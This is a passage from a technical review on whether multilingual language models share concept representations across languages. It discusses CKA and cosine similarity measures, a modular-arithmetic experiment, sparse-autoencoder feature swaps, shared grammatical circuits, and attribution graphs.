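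where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The overlap doesn't depend on where each concept lies within its subspace.

The third measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. It starts with a table of dot products between all pairs of English vectors, which records, for instance, how close CAT is to DOG. A second table does the same for French, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. In its usual linear form it reduces to

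$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{X}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{Y}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating all the French vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, and so leaves CKA unchanged. Multiplying them all by one number has no effect either.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because separately trained networks have no common coordinates. They did not want a measure that also ignores arbitrary stretching, as the older canonical correlation analysis does. They proved that such a measure can't tell representations apart when they have at least as many independent dimensions as there are test items. Activations in language models often have thousands of dimensions, so the measure would be useless on a test set of a few hundred sentences.

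A small example shows how far the three measures can diverge. Suppose the English vectors for four animals form a square, with CAT at $(1,0)$, DOG at $(0,1)$, HORSE at $(-1,0)$ and COW at $(0,-1)$.

| French arrangement | Matched cosine | Subspace overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square turned by 90°, so that CAT has DOG's direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DOG and HORSE exchanged | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
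| Same square in a separate plane | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the 90° turn, an English probe for CAT would give its highest score to the French word for cow, even though subspace overlap and CKA are both perfect. In the last row, the languages share no directions, but CKA is still 1.

### High and low scores without an obvious cause

Something like the last row occurs in practice. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies, training texts and parameters. On translated sentences, the average CKA over 36 pairs of languages was 0.76 in the last layer. A CKA of 0.76 between English and French inside one multilingual model would therefore be poor evidence that the model stores them together.

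The arrangements were similar, however. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a rotation that mapped one model's activations onto another's. When they copied rotated activations from the English model into the German one, the German model usually completed a factual sentence with the English model's answer. A multilingual model's later layers could use this kind of similarity only if the model had learned such a rotation.

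CKA also needs a baseline. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences of one language so that none was paired with its translation, the average fell to 0.18. For English and Amharic, the middle-layer score was 0.81 for true translations and 0.41 after shuffling, so the gap is more informative than the score alone. The score also depends on the unit of comparison. These figures come from weighted averages over whole sentences. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual aligned words, which is closer to comparing "cat" with "chat", CKA was only 0.36, against 0.03 after shuffling.

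Averaging over a sentence's tokens causes a separate problem for cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that, for 442 English–French sentence pairs in Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity but almost none of the variation in CKA computed on matching tokens. A language could therefore appear more or less similar to English because the tokenizer splits its text into many pieces.

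A low CKA can mislead too. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes an experiment with two identical sets of activations. Moving a single item in one copy lowered CKA to almost zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari et al. (2023) found that they could often change CKA without substantially changing what the models did.

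Similarity scores still have some predictive value. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examined how well prompt examples in one language help a model with a task in another. This transfer correlated much more strongly with the similarity of the two languages' last-layer activations than with their linguistic similarity, though the strength of the correlation varied with the task and the model. A correlation across language pairs doesn't establish that any particular concept has the same direction in both languages.

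### Why addition doesn't identify the numbers

Finding out what makes directions match across two languages requires varying the training and holding everything else constant. Riemenschneider and Frank could do this with their small model of arithmetic modulo 113 because they controlled every fact it learned. Each problem consists of a task token, two numbers and an equals sign, and the model's residual stream has 128 dimensions. They trained the model on 30% of the possible number pairs, the same ones in both languages, and tested it on the rest.

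The sums leave open which numbers match, as explained earlier, and a short derivation shows exactly how much. The model has separate parameters for a number as input and as answer, so the two roles can have different relabelings, $\sigma$ for inputs and $\tau$ for answers. A pair of relabelings keeps all additions true if

$$\tau(a+b) = \sigma(a)+\sigma(b) \quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b,$$

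with all arithmetic modulo 113. The relabelings described earlier satisfy this condition:

$$\sigma(x) = kx + d, \qquad \tau(x) = kx + 2d,$$

where $k$ is any number except 0 and $d$ is any number. The constant appears twice in $\tau$ because each sum has two inputs.

There are no other solutions. Setting $b=0$ in the condition gives $\tau(a) = \sigma(a)+\sigma(0)$. Putting this back into the condition gives

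$$\sigma(a+b)+\sigma(0) = \sigma(a)+\sigma(b).$$

Let $g(x) = \sigma(x)-\sigma(0)$. The equation becomes $g(a+b) = g(a)+g(b)$, so $g(2) = 2g(1)$, $g(3) = 3g(1)$ and so on. Therefore $g(x) = kx$ with $k = g(1)$, and $\sigma(x) = kx + d$ with $d = \sigma(0)$. There are 112 choices for $k$ and 113 for $d$, which gives the 12,656 relabelings mentioned earlier.

The same thing is easier to follow modulo 5. With $k=2$ and $d=1$, the relabelings are as follows.

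| Number $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an input, $\sigma(x) = 2x+1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| As an answer, $\tau(x) = 2x+2$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The equation $3+4=2$ becomes $2+4=1$, which is also true modulo 5, and $0+0=0$ becomes $1+1=2$. Someone who saw only a complete list of sums in unfamiliar symbols could not work out which symbol meant 3.

Subtraction narrows the choice. The constant cancels,

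$$(ka+d)-(kb+d) = k(a-b),$$

so the answers follow $\tau(x) = kx$, and zero always remains zero. The other numbers can still change places. Training on both addition and subtraction requires $2d=0$ and therefore $d=0$, which leaves 112 relabelings, and zero is still the only number that all of them leave in place.

Taking the larger of two numbers removes the remaining freedom to relabel them. Since $\max(a,a)=a$, inputs and answers must be relabeled in the same way. The relabeling must also preserve the order from 0 to 112, so it can't change any number. In the example modulo 5, $\max(3,4)=4$ would become $\max(2,4)=0$, which is false.

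### What the model learned

Riemenschneider and Frank trained models in five conditions and analysed 20 per condition, each with at least 98% accuracy on the test pairs. For each language, they averaged the activations at the equals sign over all problems with the same answer, then computed the matched cosine and the overlap of the two eight-dimensional subspaces. They also measured direct readout by giving the model a problem in one language, allowing only number tokens of the other language as answers, and checking whether the most probable one was right.

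| Training | Numbers fixed by the tasks | Subspace overlap | Matched cosine | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | 0.944 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Addition, twice | none | 0.928 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Subtraction | zero | 0.889 | −0.008 | 0.018 |
| Addition and subtraction | zero | 0.855 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Addition and maximum | all | 0.924 | 0.843 | 0.125 |

Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.21, and guessing would give a readout of 0.009. All five conditions therefore produced a shared subspace, but only adding the maximum task produced broad identity alignment.

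The averages for subtraction don't show its effect on zero. With subtraction alone, the cosine between the two languages' vectors for zero was 0.907, and direct readout of zero was correct 77.5% of the time. For the other 112 numbers, both values were near chance. With addition and subtraction together, the cosine for zero was 0.792, and readout was correct 65.8% of the time.

Riemenschneider and Frank also removed some of the ambiguity without adding a task. They retrained the addition model with a single set of number vectors per language for both inputs and answers. Inputs and answers then had to share the same relabeling, so $d = 2d$, which means $d = 0$ and zero must map to itself. Readout of zero averaged 0.856 in these models, compared with 0.013 for the other numbers. This strengthens the case that the ambiguity itself prevents alignment, because the sums were the same as before.

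Even on the maximum task, direct readout was right only one time in eight. The cosine uses centred vectors but readout uses raw activations, so a constant difference between the languages could favour the wrong tokens. The numbers also share a subspace of only about eight to ten dimensions, so many of them must lie close together. Riemenschneider and Frank conclude only that similar directions are one component of direct readability. A matched cosine of 0.84 therefore doesn't establish that the output layer can use one language's activations as if they were the other's.

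Alignment also varied between models trained in the same way. In nine of the 20 subtraction models, one language's zero was read as zero in the other, but not the reverse. In the failing direction, an average of 95% of the zero problems produced the same wrong number. In the maximum condition, it took 72 training runs to obtain 20 models that passed the accuracy threshold, though most of the rejected models missed it narrowly.

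### Removing the shared directions

The shared subspace is not an incidental similarity, because both languages depend on it. To show this, Riemenschneider and Frank removed the subspace of one language while the model solved problems in the other. If $B$ contains the eight directions from the first language and $\mu$ is the average activation in the second, the intervention replaces each activation $h$ with

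$$h' = h - BB^\top(h-\mu).$$

In the addition models, removing the other language's subspace after the last layer cut accuracy by 0.989, almost as much as removing the language's own subspace (0.992). The two controls, removing eight random directions and removing the corresponding subspace from a separately trained model, each cut accuracy by only 0.001. The controls had a larger effect in the maximum condition, about 0.23 each, but removing the other language's subspace still cut accuracy by 0.979.

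Removing the shared directions ruined addition in both languages, even though the number seven had unrelated directions in the two languages. The result of intervening on a whole subspace can therefore be misread in the same way as a similarity score. To test identity alignment by intervention, a researcher has to replace one concept with another and check that the output changes to the correct one for the new concept.

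Riemenschneider and Frank got a clearer result by training linear classifiers in one language and applying them to a second. One classifier was trained to detect whether the answer to a problem was 0, and the other whether it was 1. Half the examples were positive, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With the rest of the model frozen, the accuracies were as follows:

| Training of the model | Detecting 0 | Detecting 1 |
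|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Addition, twice | 0.493 | 0.518 |
| Subtraction | 0.843 | 0.502 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.857 | 0.505 |
| Addition and maximum | 0.759 | 0.735 |

The classifier transferred only for numbers whose directions matched, however large the shared subspace was. The same was true when the model's own parameters changed along with the classifier's. The probe studies in the previous section measured this kind of transfer. An English probe could therefore fail in Amharic even when the subspace overlap is high, and the overlap would be no reason to doubt the failure.

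### From modular arithmetic to natural languages

A single counterexample, in a model of any size, is enough to show that a shared subspace doesn't imply identity alignment. The comparison between conditions also suggests that changing the relations caused the difference in results, because the architecture and the number of languages stayed constant.

The experiment can't show how much of the alignment in a model such as Llama or Qwen comes from relations between concepts. Ordinary training text also contains names and loanwords common to several languages, passages next to their translations, and sentences that switch language partway through. Any of these can link "cat" to "chat" directly. The two artificial languages described exactly the same facts equally often, unlike English and Swahili. And because the experiment used a one-layer model, it can't show whether alignment appears in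 the middle layers of a deeper model and disappears towards the output.

Riemenschneider and Frank predict that rare concepts, and languages with little training text, will align less reliably because the model is trained on too few of the relevant relations. That would fit the poor transfer of harmfulness probes to Amharic, but so would several explanations already discussed.

### Training features to look alike

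If similarity were a good sign that two representations are interchangeable, making them more similar should make them more interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model attempted the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages (60 to 202 per model), so their results describe only successful reasoning.

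They decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few active features, here 128 at most. One autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the activations. The second, which they call geometry-invariant, also learned to give similar features to activations from the same problem, whatever the language or the position in the text. For each activation $i$, its additional training loss was essentially

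$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between two sets of features, divided by 0.1. The loss is low when activations from the same problem are much more similar to each other than to those from other problems. The language model itself did not change, so any gain in similarity came from the way the autoencoder described it.

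To test whether the features were interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang took two solutions of the same problem, for example one in French and one in German. They aligned them by counting tokens back from the end and found the features active in both. They then replaced the German values of these features with the French ones, left everything else in the activation unchanged, and let the model continue. They measured the change in its prediction of the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

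$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of token $v$ before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing. They divided it by the number of swapped features and compared the two autoencoders.

| Model | Active features shared between languages, first autoencoder | Average rise in CKA with the second | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
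| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

CKA rose at nearly all of the 78 layers, but disruption per feature fell at only half of them. Llama had by far the largest rise in CKA and mixed results from the swaps. In Gemma, the new features looked more alike across languages, yet swapping them disrupted the model more at every layer.

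Dividing by the number of features makes some of the improvements look better than they were. At layers where the languages had shared less than 15% of their active features, the total disruption rose from 0.198 to 0.301, but the number of swapped features rose from about 15 to 31, so the disruption per feature fell slightly.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the second autoencoder helps when the languages already share between 15% and 60% of features, because it improved 20 of the 24 layers in that range. But in their figures for individual layers, all 20 were in Qwen and the other four were in Phi. Qwen also improved at every layer outside the range. The results may therefore depend more on the model than on the amount of sharing.

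### Swapping in the wrong problem

A swap could also be harmless because the features have little to do with the problem. Bogdanov and Huang therefore ran two controls at seven representative layers with both autoencoders. They took the replacement values from a different problem in the first control, and shuffled the same problem's values among the shared features in the second. Unshuffled swaps from the same problem were less disruptive than swaps from a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and than shuffled swaps in 13 of 14.

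The margins were often small. At layer 29 of Qwen3 4B, with the first autoencoder, the disruption per feature was 0.0088 with values from the same problem and 0.0114 with values from a different one. In Gemma, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same one (0.0081 against 0.0088), while shuffled values were far more disruptive (0.0645). The features Gemma shares between languages must have mattered to its predictions, but they seem to have contained little information about which problem it was solving.

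The most consistently shared features are real similarities between languages, but they too concern the format of a solution more than its mathematics. Many responded to the full stop or colon at the end of the reasoning, and one responded to the verb that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish. A high score on matched problems may come from such features. To check, a researcher can compare that score with the score for different problems in the same format.

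The swap results also depend on whether the activations are standardised first. When Bogdanov and Huang standardised them, the ranking of the two autoencoders reversed at three of the six layers they could compare. It stayed the same at both Qwen layers, so the improvement in Qwen is the most reliable result of the study.

### Shared spelling

Languages with the same script have many words in common, and a word with the same spelling usually has the same token. The model then starts from the same input vector in both languages, whatever the word means in each. "Winter" means the same thing in Dutch and English, but "brand" means fire in Dutch. High similarity between two languages' activations for a word they spell the same way may only reflect the spelling.

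Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, separated spelling from meaning by changing the vocabulary. They trained four versions of a small Dutch–English model on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch. In the first version, the two languages shared an input vector for every word spelled the same in both. In the second, they shared vectors only for words that also had the same meaning, such as "winter", and in the third only for false friends, such as "brand". In the fourth, they shared vectors only for names and punctuation, so even "winter" had separate Dutch and English vectors.

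For each test word, the researchers averaged its activations over 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences and computed the cosine between the two averages. The averages were similar when both languages used the same input vector for the word, whether or not its meanings matched. They were dissimilar when each language had its own vector, even if the word meant the same in both. So in these models the cosine mainly reflected whether the languages shared a token for the word. A test restricted to words like "winter" would have found a shared concept in the first version and none in the fourth, although the words' meanings were the same in both versions.

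Škrjanec and colleagues also measured the models' surprisal for these words in sentences from reading experiments. Surprisal, $-\log_2 p(w)$, is low when the model gives word $w$ a high probability. With a common vector, both "winter" and "brand" words had lower surprisal than control words that exist in only one language. People who read Dutch and English usually recognise words like "winter" faster than other words, but they read false friends like "brand" more slowly or at the same speed.

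The models' advantage on words that occur in both languages seems to come from how often those tokens appeared in training. In Dutch sentences, a false friend's frequency in English also lowered its surprisal, and after accounting for English frequency, the advantage of false friends over control words was no longer significant (p = 0.06). For words like "winter", the frequencies in the two languages were too closely correlated to separate their effects. Better prediction of a word that occurs in both languages is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

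The models were small and trained on only 100 million different tokens of English, so larger ones may align translations much better. The prediction tests used only 22 sentences for words with the same meaning and 32 for false friends. Transfer does not require shared spelling, since K and colleagues removed it from multilingual BERT's training with little loss. According to Škrjanec and colleagues, Kallini and colleagues (2025) found that giving false friends a shared vector improved results on question answering and similar tasks, compared with no overlap. A shared token may thus help the model while making its similarity scores harder to interpret.

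The simplest precaution is to leave out words that share a token. Choosing languages with different scripts does not fully solve the problem. For example, the solutions in Bogdanov and Huang's study contain digits and punctuation in every language, including Russian and Chinese, and several of the most widely shared features respond to these characters. False friends are more useful as hard negatives than as words to discard. If a similarity measure reflects meaning, French "chat" should be closer to English "cat" than to English "chat".

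## Finding features and circuits that several languages share

A similarity score compares whole activations, so it doesn't identify which concepts two languages share. Researchers therefore break each activation into parts and check whether the part for, say, plural nouns is the same in French and Turkish. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to do this for grammatical concepts in 23 languages.

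### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bogdanov and Huang used, writes each activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that feature is active. The vector $b$ is the same for every activation, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to explain. In an ideal case, the activation at the French word "chats" might consist of a feature for cats at strength 5, one for plurals at 3 and one for French at 2, with all the others at 0.

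The strengths come from a simple formula,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big),$$

in which ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $v_i$ to minimise

$$\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term measures the error and the second penalises the features' total strength, so most features stay at 0 for any given activation. The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a gated autoencoder, which determines which features are active separately from how strong they are.

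The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts in which it is active.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained one autoencoder for Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and one for Aya 23 8B, which Cohere developed for 23 languages. Both autoencoders learned from middle-layer activations on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a collection of mostly English text. To check the Llama autoencoder in other languages, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than replacing the activations with zeros, the score was 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese.

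These scores are fairly high, but training the autoencoder on mostly English text could still make the languages appear to share more than they do. When little of the training text is Chinese, learning a feature that is active only in Chinese barely reduces the autoencoder's loss. If Llama had a separate direction for some concept in Chinese, that direction would probably end up in $\varepsilon(x)$, and the features left to analyse would mostly be those that Chinese shares with English. Training a second autoencoder on equal amounts of each language would test this.

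### Choosing the features for a concept

Brinkmann and colleagues first trained a logistic probe for each concept in each language, for example one for past tense in German. The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. The researchers then looked for the features that most affected each probe's score. Patching the features one at a time would require a separate run for each of more than 30,000 features, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

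$$\text{effect of feature } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

Here $m$ is the probe's score, and the derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes with the feature's strength. The formula multiplies this rate by the change in strength that a patch would make. Because the rate can vary over that change, Brinkmann and colleagues evaluated it at ten points between the original and patched strengths.

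For each probe, they kept the 32 features with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between languages by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For most concepts, the overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, despite their different training data.

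Comparing the feature sets of different concepts is more informative than comparing random sets of 32 features. Random sets would almost never share a feature, but real sets can overlap because some features are active in nearly every sentence. Among the features that several languages shared, the average overlap between two concepts was 13.9%. The overlap between singular number and masculine gender was 40.6%, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words such as French "il" that are both singular and masculine. A feature can therefore appear in the sets of many languages without representing the specific concept the researcher had in mind.

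### Removing the shared features

Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activation:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was among the top 32 for the same concept in at least two languages. When they removed all the multilingual features, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered accuracy to 64%. They also removed the features that were important in just one language, and concluded that the probes rely mainly on the multilingual ones.

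Two languages out of 23 is a low threshold, since a feature that only Spanish and Portuguese use would pass it. The result for the top quarter is more convincing, but Brinkmann and colleagues ranked the features by the strength of their effect as well as by the number of languages, so the features in that quarter may have mattered so much partly because they were strong. One could test this by removing equally strong features that only one language uses.

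The test is also partly circular, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on the probes and then measured the damage to the same probes. This shows which features the probes depend on, but the model may depend on different ones. On their project page, Brinkmann and colleagues write that removing the features brings the model's own grammatical predictions close to chance, but the paper reports this result only for the probes.

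### Editing translations

Their translation experiment is better evidence about the model. For each concept, Brinkmann and colleagues chose one multilingual feature by hand and fixed its strength at a value $c$ while the model translated a sentence:

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,v_i.$$

For instance, they could activate a past-tense feature while the model translated a present-tense sentence. They tested tense, number and gender in English, French and German, and tense and number in Turkish, with 64 sentences per setting. To score a translation, they had the model read it again without intervention and checked whether the probe for the edited concept gave a different answer than it did for the normal translation, which could only happen if the text had changed.

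Editing one feature often changed the translation as intended, although for some concepts it usually didn't. The edits were fairly specific, since they rarely changed the outputs of probes for other concepts. This shows that a single direction can affect the same grammatical property in several output languages.

However, the edits had to be unnaturally strong. Brinkmann and colleagues set $c$ to a multiple of the highest strength they had observed in ordinary text. When they tried the method on more natural sentences, they had to tune it separately for each concept and language. If a feature had the same role in every language, one setting should have worked for all of them. Some edits failed or produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected the probes had little influence on what the model wrote. Bogdanov and Huang's swaps also showed that features that look alike across languages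 aren't always interchangeable.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies that raise general doubts about sparse autoencoders. In these studies, autoencoders found interpretable features even in untrained models, and learned different features when researchers trained them twice on the same data. Researchers who find a plural feature that is active in twenty languages therefore still have to show, by intervening on the feature, that the model uses it.

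### Agreement in 29 languages

A feature belongs to one point in the model's computation, while a circuit is the chain of components that together produce an answer. *The Same but Different* (2025) reported evidence that models use the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 languages in six models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

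They studied how a verb changes with its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks". To choose the verb's ending, the model has to move information about the subject to the position where it predicts the verb. Attention heads do this. Each layer has many of them, and each one copies information from some earlier tokens to the current one.

All the prompts were versions of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun] [verb]" in the language being tested. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and whose two forms differed in just the last token. For example, Spanish "meto" (I put) and "metes" (you put) both begin with the token "met", so the model only has to choose between "o" and "es".

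They ran the model on the prompt with "tú" and replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the prompt with "yo". Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "o" minus its score for "es". The head's importance is then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{tú}}}{\Delta_{\text{yo}} - \Delta_{\text{tú}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the preference for "o". Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in Spanish. Gidi and colleagues ignored whether each effect was positive or negative and computed the correlation between the maps of two languages in the same model.

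Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. Averages for each change of subject ranged from 0.50 ("they" to "we") to 0.69 ("I" to "you"). Individual correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

All the prompts had the same structure, which could by itself make the maps similar. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish provide a partial control, because their verbs don't change with the subject. For these languages, Gidi and colleagues used a second measure, the rise in the score of the correct token alone. On this measure, the maps of languages whose verbs change were much more similar to each other than to the maps of these four languages. English verbs change only in the third person singular, and in all six models, English resembled the languages with changing verbs more for third person singular subjects than for other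 subjects.

Part of this difference could be noise, though. In Swedish, "talar" is correct after every pronoun, so patching a head can restore little, and the map may consist largely of random variation. Noisy maps correlate weakly even if the underlying circuits are the same. Gidi and colleagues could check this by splitting the Swedish prompts in half and comparing the maps from each half. If those two maps correlate weakly, the low correlation between Swedish and Spanish is little evidence that their circuits differ.

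They also found that in languages whose verbs change form, the most important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. When the same head was important in two languages, its division of attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else had an average similarity of 0.93. Most heads would look alike on this measure, because more than two thirds of the attention went to "everything else". Even the average profiles of the two groups of languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

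Even if a model uses the same attention head for two languages, it may represent the subject differently in each. For example, the head could copy "first person" from the pronoun to the verb along one direction in Spanish and another in Hindi.

### Using one language's direction in another

Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions themselves. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction by trying to change the model's output with it. Take the sentences "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", and let $x$ be an activation from the first and $s$ the activation at the same place in the second. If $a$ is a direction of length 1, the intervention is

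$$x' = x + (s^\top a - x^\top a)\,a.$$

It replaces the part of $x$ along $a$ with the corresponding part of $s$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. Training adjusts $a$ until the model continues the first sentence with "are" instead of "is". The researchers then used the same $a$, without retraining, on pairs of sentences in other languages. If a direction trained on Italian changes "is" to "are" in English, the two languages must encode number along directions that are at least similar. This method comes closer to testing identity alignment than comparing the locations of heads does.

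The study covered three constructions in fifteen languages, though not every construction in every language. The constructions were agreement in number, pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and questions about an object ("I know what she saw"). The four models had between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. Two of them, mGPT and Tiny Aya, were explicitly multilingual, and the others were versions of Llama 3.2.

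As controls, Boguraev and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", which a direction for number should not affect. They also applied each direction to the other two constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in either control, for every construction and model.

Since the sentences were close translations of each other, a direction might have matched particular words instead of a grammatical concept. To test this, the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", and the directions for number still worked. For object questions, the corresponding test mostly gave no significant advantage over unrelated words. Both tests changed only the continuations and kept the rest of the sentence, so the directions may still depend on the templates.

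### Similar grammar or more training data

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured the grammatical difference between two languages with a standard database of syntactic properties, such as word order. They ran a regression for each of nine positions in the sentences. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference reduced their transfer score by between 0.32 and 1.04 points, and all nine effects were significant (p < 0.001). Model size had no significant effect on its own, although four models is a small sample for testing that.

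Rahbar, by contrast, found no reliable decline with distance, but tested a single model and took the directions from probes. Boguraev and colleagues tested four models and trained their directions to change the output, so their evidence for a decline is stronger, at least for the mostly European languages they studied.

To compare grammar with the amount of training data, they looked at mGPT, the only one of their models with public training data. They gave each language a hub score for how much transfer it sends to and receives from the others, and correlated it with two other quantities:

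| Correlation of hub score with | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Object questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Number of documents in the training data | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Grammatical similarity has the higher correlation each time, but the difference is small for pronoun gender. Each correlation is based on only seven to thirteen languages. Object questions have seven, so even a correlation of 0.75 is borderline significant. Most of the languages also have plenty of training text, so the comparison can't show what happens in a language with little, such as Amharic.

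The result also doesn't establish that grammar itself is the cause. Languages with similar grammar tend to share more tokens and related words too, and Boguraev and colleagues found that all these measures correlate. In the examples for pronoun gender, the woman is called "Maria" in German, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, so the model may receive the same input vectors for her name in these languages. But shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because transfer between languages with different scripts was also above the controls.

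### The opposite of "small"

Each of the grammar experiments follows one step of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole computation behind an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, rather than describing activations, and has 30 million features in total. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others for one prompt, and removed the unimportant features.

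The three graphs had the same outline. Some features represented smallness and others represented the request for an opposite. Together they led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and selected "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs.

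They then changed each part of the computation in turn:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features for the prompt's language with those for another, and the answer changed to that language.

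In the first experiment, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, but the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times the original. This consistency is better evidence of a common mechanism than the similarity of the graphs, which may be partly due to the prompts being translations. A useful comparison would be the graph for a prompt with the same form but a different task, such as naming a country's capital.

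The graphs also omit a crucial step from "small" to "large". The features for opposites act mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method takes attention as given without explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

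To measure how general the sharing is, they recorded which features were active anywhere in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they compared the overlap in active features between a paragraph and its translation with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, and the middle layers shared more features across languages. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), shared representations also form in models trained on data in several languages but not English.

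Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, according to Anthropic. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. This is consistent with larger models having more abstract concepts, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model also needs its own transcoder, and the quality of the transcoders could affect how many features appear to be shared.

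Using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline controls for features that represent full stops and other things found in any text. It doesn't control for features that represent a particular year or quantity, because a translation usually keeps the original's numbers, while an unrelated paragraph has different ones. Unrelated paragraphs containing the same numbers would be a fairer baseline.

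## Moving a concept from one language to another inside the model

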